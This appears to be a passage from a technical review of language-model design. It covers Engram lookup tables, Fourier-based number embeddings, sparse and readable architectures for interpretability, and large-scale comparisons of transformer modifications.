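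In the same experiments, Engram's gate mostly let through rare phrases, although common ones accounted for many of the lookups. Its designers had expected it to store names and stock phrases. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", which refers to an obscure novel by Anthony Burgess, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the title's other three tokens. In one group of tables, the rows that Chen and colleagues had counted more than a thousand times in a sample of ordinary text accounted for 32% of lookups but under 4% of the estimated influence on the network. The gate also depends on context, and its squared value for "a good" was 57 times larger in a sentence about the key to a good holiday than in one about a good and clear reason.

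The experts see common phrases constantly and may learn them without the table, which would make the table most useful for what the rest of the network rarely sees in training. That would also make the table hard to shrink. DeepSeek's tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the released files. Compressing them to about one bit per number lowered the model's score by 6.2 points on the least-known quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.5 points on the best-known quarter.

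Qwen's version has a single module at layer 2, covers phrases of two and three tokens, keeps the convolution and does not merge equivalent tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that adding rows to the table kept lowering the loss, but benchmark accuracy levelled off. With the total number of weights fixed, the split that gave the lowest loss did not give the best accuracy. The rule of 20 to 25% came from loss alone, so it may not be the right one for a model that people will use.

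### Outside tests and rival designs

Other groups have tested Engram at small scale and found much smaller gains. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, added a lookup table to plain transformers, so its Engram models had extra weights. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of trained weights equal by removing experts. Each team also proposed its own variant. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for *FactorEngram* and nine for *Memory Grafting*.

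| Test | Network size (weights) | No table | Engram | The team's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 340 million | 48.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 billion | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| *Memory Grafting* | 0.92 billion | 45.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| *Memory Grafting* | 2.8 billion | 52.0 | 52.4 | 53.9 |

Engram's advantage ranges from −0.6 to 1.0 points. The one loss comes entirely from a test of yes-or-no questions, where the score fell by 9 points; without that test, Engram is about half a point ahead. At 1 billion weights, the Baidu team's Engram model was no better than the plain transformer at predicting text and worse on two of three tests of finding facts in a long prompt. Rivals ran these reproductions and may have tuned them less well than the original, but the gains here are far below the 27-billion-weight model's 3 and 5 points. Engram may need a bigger network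 or more training to help, or DeepSeek may have been better at making it work.

In FactorEngram, the Baidu variant, each row holds a list of amounts, one for each component in a dictionary that all phrases share. Each component has its own gate, because a single gate can only turn a whole entry up or down. That is awkward for a phrase like "the bank", where some of the stored information concerns money and some concerns rivers. A penalty encourages each phrase to use few components. The designers took this idea from sparse coding, which interpretability researchers use to split the activity of trained models into separate features. Replacing the separate gates with a single one lowered average accuracy in the smaller model from 49.8 to 48.2.

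Yang and colleagues at Baidu also disagree with DeepSeek about where the table should go. In DeepSeek's tests with a 12-layer model, layer 2 was the best place for a single module. In a 24-layer model, Yang's team got better results towards the middle and settled on layers 10 and 12. If a table helps because early layers no longer have to assemble names, placing it halfway up should lose most of the benefit. But DeepSeek judged placement by validation loss, while Yang's team also counted retrieval from long prompts, which improved most as the table moved deeper.

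*Memory Grafting* copies a trained model's contents as well as its structure. The team ran a finished model with 35 billion weights over the 3 million most common phrases of two to four tokens and stored its internal numbers for the last token of each. A new model then used these frozen entries, with an ordinary Engram table for all other phrases. This variant scored best on all nine benchmarks at 2.8 billion weights. It also had the most stored numbers, since the frozen entries did not count as trained weights, but the result shows that one network's representation of a phrase can be useful to another.

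At the other extreme, *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses no table. Without any retraining, it averages a model's input embeddings for the last few tokens and adds the result back in the middle of the network, scaled by how well it matches the current state. In six models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, this raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points. PopQA scores rose by at most 0.3 points, as expected, since the method adds no new facts. The largest gain, 6.6 points, was on a set of science questions where scores also varied a lot between runs.

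*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) examined a rule for composing a phrase's representation from its parts. In a small language model, the rule improved Engram tables of every size tested but did almost nothing without a table.

### Fixed form, learned contents

Engram is a weaker counterexample to Sutton's argument than it seems. Its designers decided by hand that phrases of two to four tokens should have their own storage, but training fills the rows, and a larger table can use more memory without any redesign. Sutton warns about built-in knowledge that stops improving as resources grow. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of rows about 40-fold, to 10 million, on a fixed network with 3 billion weights, the loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes.

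Two details fit the warning better. The first is that merging "Apple" with "apple" builds in human knowledge about spelling. This was among the most valuable parts of the original design, but it is wrong for a text that distinguishes the company from the fruit, and the gate and the rest of the network then have to correct the mistake. The second is Qwen's finding that accuracy levels off while the loss keeps falling. If that holds generally, adding rows is a less effective use of extra resources than the straight line suggests.

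The exact-match rule may be temporary. *Lngram* (2026) converts the model's internal numbers for each token into one of a limited set of learned codes, and uses the sequence of codes to select the row, so phrases with different wording can in principle share a row. The mapping from phrases to rows is therefore learned during training instead of being fixed by the designer. The drawback is that the computer cannot fetch a row early, because it has to run part of the network to find out which row it needs.

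## Fourier features in number embeddings

A lookup table suits common phrases, but there are too many numbers to give each its own row, and most rarely occur in text. Language models usually handle numbers as they handle words, giving each token an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents it at the input to the first layer. The architecture doesn't encode that 48 comes right after 47. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen models give each digit a token, while recent Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

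Even without built-in structure, training arranges number embeddings in a pattern regular enough to write as a formula. A designer can therefore compute the embeddings directly, which copies the learned structure more literally than adding a gate or a convolution does.

### Circles inside trained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, after further training on sums of two numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They converted each layer's output into a score for every possible answer, then used Fourier analysis to break the scores down into waves. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and another raised the scores of all numbers ending in 8. Long waves raised the scores of numbers near 108, and the sum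 of all the waves peaked at 108.

The same network trained on addition from random weights developed no such waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy when it started with embeddings from a pretrained model. This paper therefore included a small test of building the structure in.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training on addition. Each model represents a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and along a straight line. The numbers 7, 17 and 27, for example, share a position on the circle with period 10.

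To check that GPT-J, one of the three, uses these positions, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the circles and line for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activity for the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. For multiplication by 1.5, the circles and line raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activity, and did less well than a generic summary of the activity, so the model probably uses something else there as well.

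### Adding 27 and 48

Each number becomes an angle on each circle. On the period-10 circle, consecutive numbers are 36° apart, so 27 is at 7 × 36° = 252°. On the period-100 circle, they are 3.6° apart, so 27 is at 97.2°. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle and dropping full turns.

| Circle | 27 | 48 | Sum of angles | After dropping full turns | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
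| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° | 180° | Last digit 5 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 270° | 75 |

The model never has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the period-100 circle represents the whole of 27, not just its first digit. The period-10 circle protects against small errors. If the period-100 circle is off by 7°, it gives about 77 instead of 75. The period-10 circle gives a last digit of 5, and the nearest number to 77 that ends in 5 is 75.

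A network stores a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so adding angles takes some multiplication:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On the period-10 circle, 27 has coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 has coordinates (0.31, −0.95). For 27 + 48, the angle-addition formulas give (−1, 0), the point at 180°.

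In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the circles for the sum, and later blocks turn them into an answer. The study of GPT-2-XL agrees about the representation but describes a conflicting mechanism, in which attention layers mainly work out the remainders and feed-forward blocks estimate the rough size.

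### Patterns that look useful and are not

In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which describes a shared addition mechanism in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The full paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), traces the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward block. These units fall into separate groups, one for each Fourier period.

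Llama also arranges the twelve months in a circle, which seems ideal for this question, but it does the sum in base 10 instead. A designer who saw the circle of months and built in period-12 arithmetic would have copied something that the model does not use for the task. (Goodfire changed the model's answers by moving the points around the number circles, but it had to make the circles many times larger than normal, and it calls the account incomplete.)

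Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a broader warning in *Convergent Evolution*. They found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every trained model they examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers. The waves even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

They then trained several architectures with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored about 0 even though its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's, because unrelated variation among its embeddings obscured the wave. Finding a Fourier pattern in a trained model is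 therefore weak evidence that the model can use it.

### One token for each number

The team that analysed GPT-2-XL, joined by one more researcher, went on to design an embedding from the result, so there is no doubt here that the observation came first. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, short for Fourier Number Embedding, give every number a single token, whatever its length, and compute its embedding from its value $x$:

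$$\mathrm{FoNE}(x)=\left[\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T_i},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T_i}\right]_i,\qquad T_i=10^{i}$$

Each digit gets one cosine and sine pair. The number 75 needs periods of 10 and 100, so its code is (−1, 0, 0, −1), the two points reached in the sum above. For 4.17 the periods are 10, 1 and 0.1, and the angles are about 150°, 61° and 252°. The rest of the embedding can be zeros. To write a number, the network outputs a pair for each digit, and a fixed rule matches each pair to the closest of ten evenly spaced points.

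FoNE leaves out the circles of period 2 and 5 that trained models have. In an ablation, adding them made almost no difference. A version with only period 5 got 1.5% of decimal additions right, because it cannot tell 2 from 7. Goodfire suggests that trained models may need the extra circles because their large circles are imprecise. An embedding computed exactly from a formula does not have that problem.

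The design is closer to a hard constraint than to an optional component. Later layers can transform the code freely, but training cannot give 911 or 1984 an embedding of its own. Zhou and colleagues argue that later layers can supply the meanings such numbers have beyond their value. A code based on value also places version 4.10 of a program before version 4.9, because the value alone does not contain the release order.

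### Results on arithmetic

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, each on one kind of arithmetic. They compared FoNE with one token per digit, with ordinary tokens of up to three digits, and with xVal, which multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. The time is for one pass through the decimal addition training data.

| Encoding | Tokens for the longest decimal | Training time (min:s) | Decimal addition (%) | Subtraction (%) | Multiplication (%) |
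|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 3:18 | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 7 | 11:48 | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Up to three digits per token | 3 | 6:46 | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 1 | 3:17 | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

Encoding numbers as single digits also nearly solves the addition and subtraction tasks, so FoNE's advantages are clearer in speed and data. On six-digit decimal addition, FoNE reached 99% accuracy with a 64th of the examples that the two multi-token encodings needed. With FoNE and 200,000 examples, a one-layer model with 8.3 million weights reached 97%. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that a 38-million-weight transformer with FoNE beat Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model about 30 times as large that had been fine-tuned on the same tasks.

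FoNE both represents numbers with circles and puts each number in one token, so either change could explain its results. A single token is not enough, since xVal also uses one and fails almost completely. A better control gave each digit one coordinate, so that 567 became the list 5, 6, 7. It reached 99.3% on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE did better after six. Circles therefore help, mainly by making the network learn faster. Much of the accuracy comes from supplying the digits exactly, in whatever form.

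The comparison with models trained from scratch also overstates how much FoNE would help language models, because the baselines had no ordinary text to learn the circles from. GPT-2-XL learned its circles through pretraining on text.

### Rival encodings

Representing numbers as angles on circles turns addition into rotation but doesn't simplify multiplication in the same way. To find the last digit of 27 × 48 on the period-10 circle, a network has to rotate by the angle of 27, which is 252°, forty-eight times. The total is 33 full turns plus 216°, which corresponds to 6, the last digit of 1,296. This requires 48 as a quantity, not as a set of angles. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, prove more generally that a network multiplying in such a code has to decode the numbers, multiply them and encode the result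 again. Taking logarithms first would make multiplication easy but addition hard. They tried to give a model both codes and have it select between them, but this didn't work.

Their own encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64 binary digits that computers use to store a decimal number, plus the binary digits of the number's reciprocal to help with division. They trained small GPT-2-style models on text and arithmetic together, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. BitTokens were nearly perfect on comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and xVal did badly on everything.

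FoNE's earlier success at multiplication was on numbers of at most three digits, which is a much easier problem. Kreitner and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design, but their proof predicts the failure they found.

The representation that language models learn in training works well for the arithmetic common in text. BitTokens, which comes from computer hardware rather than from inside a language model, did better on harder arithmetic. Models that wrote their answers in ordinary digits beat both at averaging several numbers, probably because they could work in stages over several tokens, while a single-token model must produce the whole answer at once.

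A much easier change is to split long numbers into tokens from the right, where commas would go, instead of from the left. According to *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026), this improves whole-number arithmetic by up to 20%.

### Large models and calculators

No one has published a test of FoNE in a large general-purpose language model. Zhou and colleagues left that to future work, and Kreitner and colleagues tested it only in small models. How its gain changes with scale is therefore unknown, but there are good reasons to expect it to shrink.

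Large models already have this structure. Fu and colleagues could read remainders almost perfectly from the embeddings of pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, even for numbers that span several tokens. The learned structure is not always exact. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports one exception, OLMo 2 32B, and finds that imprecise embeddings explain some arithmetic errors. Moving those embeddings closer to the model's own pattern reduced the errors. The repair uses the same discovery as FoNE, but it does not change how the model reads numbers and is easier to apply to a finished model.

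FoNE helps most with addition, which large models already do well. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and told them not to use calculators. Nearly all were excellent at addition. On multiplication and division, models that did little or no step-by-step reasoning got fewer than 60% of the significant digits right, and reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. An encoding that makes addition easier would not have fixed either problem.

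A calculator gives the right answer if the model enters the calculation correctly, whereas a network that does the arithmetic itself might get it wrong. Kreitner and colleagues object that a model has to notice each calculation, write it out and wait for the result, and that it cannot use a calculator for numbers that arise midway through its internal processing. That objection is fair for a quick estimate inside a longer argument, but weaker for anything that must be exact.

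The stronger argument for single-token numbers is that they save a lot of computation when a model reads numbers in bulk. A large table may hold hundreds of thousands of numbers, and cutting each from three or six tokens to one helps even if the model never adds them. Specialised systems have started to use Fourier codes this way. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) encodes the prices of items that a shopper has clicked on, then compresses the sequence into a few tokens for a language model that makes recommendations.

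One of the two methods in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) is less intrusive. It keeps the ordinary text tokens and adds a Fourier code with periods from a thousandth to a trillion, along with the number's sign and rough size. The model can still treat 911 as a phone number and can ignore the code where it does not help. This kind of design would be the natural one to try in a large model.

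## Sparse connections built in to make models readable

Designers added lookup tables, gates and short convolutions to lower a model's loss or save computation. Designers may also build in structure so that people can understand the finished model, and may accept worse performance in return.

Convolution offers both benefits. Olah and colleagues note that a researcher studying a convolutional network has one unit to examine for each feature, while a neuroscientist studying a brain faces tens of thousands of shifted copies. They compare a repeated feature to a function pasted in many places, which a reader needs to understand only once. They thought that building in the right symmetries might make the early layers of an image network another ten times simpler to study.

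Sharing weights does little for language models, where the main obstacle is that a single unit often seems to do several unrelated jobs.

### More concepts than neurons

Interpretability researchers call the units of a feed-forward block neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to things with no obvious connection. A well-known example in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the combined activity of many neurons and letting the directions overlap.

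Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. In an idealised version, each concept is an arrow of length 1 on a graph of one neuron's activity against the other's, and the arrows are spaced 72° apart. The next layer reads a concept by measuring how far the activity extends along its arrow.

| Concepts present | Reading for "dog" | Reading for "apple" | Reading for "heart" |
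|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

If the next layer ignores readings below 0.5, it identifies a single concept correctly but misidentifies a dog and a heart together as an apple. The scheme is therefore useful when concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in text.

If superposition is common, individual neurons are the wrong things to look at. Many researchers have instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long dictionary. Many of the entries match recognisable concepts, and Anthropic has scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its production models. But researchers who use this method study an approximation of the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*,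 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that the results may partly reflect the chosen method, and that some of the explanations involve thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections. The alternative is to train a model that has less superposition.

### Softmax Linear Units

The first serious attempt in language models came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that each neuron applies to its input. Normally a neuron's output depends only on its own input. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the neurons in a layer compete:

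$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

An input of (4, 0, 0, 0), with everything on one neuron, comes out almost unchanged. An input of (1, 1, 1, 1), which spreads the same total over four neurons, shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This creates pressure during training to represent a concept with its own neuron.

With this change alone, the neurons looked much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then removed the penalty by adding a normalisation step after the SoLU, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size. Between 10 million and 50 billion weights, the new design always performed like an ordinary model of 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

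To test readability, the researchers looked at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They examined 60 neurons per model, so this gain amounts to about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

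The normalisation step also partly defeated the SoLU's purpose. It divides out the overall size of the activity, so a spread-out pattern that the competition had shrunk comes back at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network still used overlapping features, now hidden in weak activations where a researcher would not look. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the recovery in performance also supports their suspicion.

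They still considered SoLU an improvement, since it let them understand neurons in the first feed-forward block, where they had previously made almost no progress. Anthropic later added a note that it had become more pessimistic about the readability test, because a neuron's strongest activations give little information about its other activations.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, restricted the connections. One way to think about superposition is that an ordinary, densely connected model approximates a much larger network with few connections, so they tried to train the sparse network directly:

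1. Training starts with an ordinary transformer in which every weight is free.
2. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero.
3. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survives.

A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if later updates are large enough, so training determines which connections survive and the designers set only their number. This assumes less than convolution, which also fixes where the connections go. The limit on connections is strict, and giving each neuron only a few makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons. A milder rule leaves only about a quarter of the activations non-zero.

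Gao and colleagues trained the models on 35 billion tokens of Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of model parts, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

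One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. From the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark and copies the type.
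3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The researchers tested their understanding of a second circuit, which counts how deeply a list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Another produces an output only when this average is high enough to outscore an attention sink. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising mistake is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

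These were the easier cases, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In more complex tasks, some neurons still did more than one job.

### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips multiply matrices in solid blocks, so scattered non-zero weights have to be handled by slower general-purpose circuits. On an Nvidia H100, those circuits do about a sixteenth as many operations a second as the dense-matrix circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones, which would rule out training a readable leading model this way.

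In a model of fixed size, leaving fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, because training has more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists that limit and the extra computation as open problems.

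The OpenAI team sees two ways around this problem. One is to scale readable models up to about GPT-3's ability and look for patterns that larger dense models might share. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activity at each layer. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect.

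### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later examined the surviving weights one at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed only if its rule also held on new text.

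| Model | Share of weights at zero | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | none | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable short rule describing when they matter. Even where such a rule exists, it doesn't explain what the weight does.

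Other researchers have tried larger models with much milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes transformers with about 416 million weights that predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest keeps one weight in ten, or about 42 million, which is in the range where Gao and colleagues ran into difficulty.

### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

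All this work assumes that ordinary networks are tangled. Cammarata, who co-discovered the original evidence for superposition, rejected that assumption in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper returns to an InceptionV1 circuit where a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover, but no later layer reads that combination of neurons.

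Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. In smaller versions, single neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. If this holds generally, architecture changes meant only to help deep networks learn have also made them more readable, without reducing performance.

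The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, but concedes that the figure depends on how one defines a job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

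Two other groups reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a question about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

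Readable neurons are useful in practice, though not always the best tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### The reply

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, repeats the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the three other families of dense models.

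This shows that larger models contain more to read, not that each neuron is harder to read. The reply does not test Cammarata's 90%, although a test is planned. In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reminds readers that interpretability is meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Most of Goodfire's figures describe how neurons behave on text, and a neuron that is easy to describe on that text could still behave differently in a rare situation.

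The estimates also depend heavily on the test. Elhage and colleagues judged about 35% of neurons readable in their ordinary models, while an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 judged about 1.7% readable in its model. The models also differed, so nobody can say how much of the rise to 90% comes from better networks and how much from better tools or looser criteria.

Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, sparse training produces a short list of connections, which readable neurons alone do not. A person can check all nine connections in the string-closing circuit, but not the connections among 286,000 neurons. That may justify training a small sparse model to study, but it is a weak reason to use 100 times the computation on a model for general use, especially if ordinary improvements are making neurons readable anyway.

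## How built-in structure fares across many architectures as scale grows

Most of the gains described so far come from teams that tested their own designs, and teams rarely publish designs that fail. Studies in which one team trains many published designs under the same conditions give a better idea of how often such designs help.

### Forty changes under one recipe

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 changes to the transformer and compared each with a plain model of 223 million weights. With a few exceptions, they matched each new model to the plain one in number of weights or amount of computation, and kept nearly all the training settings the same. They pretrained the models on web text, then trained them further on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. They also trained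 each design from scratch to translate English into German.

Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The table shows some changes that resemble the structures in earlier sections. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

| Design | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
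| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward block | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 |
| Convolution instead of self-attention | 4.07 | 1.989 | 63.1 | 24.7 |
| Attention patterns that ignore the words | 4.08 | 2.009 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| The same patterns added to ordinary attention | 3.42 | 1.828 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
| Product key memory, a learned lookup | 0.25 | 1.798 | 75.2 | 26.7 |

Replacing self-attention with patterns that don't depend on the words, which is a hard constraint, lowered the SuperGLUE score by 17 points. Adding the same patterns to ordinary attention as an optional part raised the score by 3.6 points, although that model also had 31% more weights.

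Hand-set attention heads caused only small losses in experiments by You et al. and Raganato et al., but both groups tested them only on translation, so the harm to a general language model may be greater.

Product key memory retrieves a few stored values for each token. It lowered the loss, but each training step took 14 times as long, which Narang and colleagues attribute to an inefficient implementation. Engram later made this kind of lookup practical by computing the row numbers directly from the text.

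The changes that did help were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or they added weights or slowed training. Several of the other helpful changes had been invented in the codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that a design's success can depend partly on the software around it. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions of them. Six replied, and all said the versions were correct.

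Five years later, two of the changes that had given small gains were standard. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) list SwiGLU and RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation step, among the usual parts of models such as Llama and Qwen. They used this design as their baseline and tested 19 newer configurations against it. Each model had 1.2 billion weights and trained on 23 billion tokens. They compared the models by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, where three runs of the baseline from different random starts had a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

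If none of the 19 changes had any effect, testing each one at a 5% error rate would flag at least one 62% of the time. Six changes looked better than the plain model by the ordinary standard, but only two passed a stricter one that allows for 19 tests. One of the two was HybridNorm, which moves a normalisation step. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with it at 3 billion weights, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three runs, which had different random starts.

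The other, Softpick, was designed to remove attention sinks. It subtracts $1/n$ from each attention weight, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and sets negative results to zero. If a head can attend to four tokens and none of them match, it would normally give each one 25%. Softpick reduces all four weights to zero, so the head can add nothing to the output without needing a sink.

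| Change to the plain model | Average accuracy, 1.2 billion weights (%) | Average accuracy, 3 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Softpick | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| HybridNorm | 49.0 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm (rescaled queries and keys) | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| QK-Norm and a gate on each head's output | 48.6 | Not tested |
| Squared activation, from Primer | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Sigmoid attention (weights need not add up to one) | 32.2 | 31.9 |

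Sigmoid attention also removes the pressure that creates sinks, but it performed very badly here. Although its loss was only 2.4% higher than the plain model's, its accuracy was 16 points lower, so comparing only loss would have missed most of the damage. Removing a sink helps only if the replacement still lets a head concentrate on the right token, as Softpick does.

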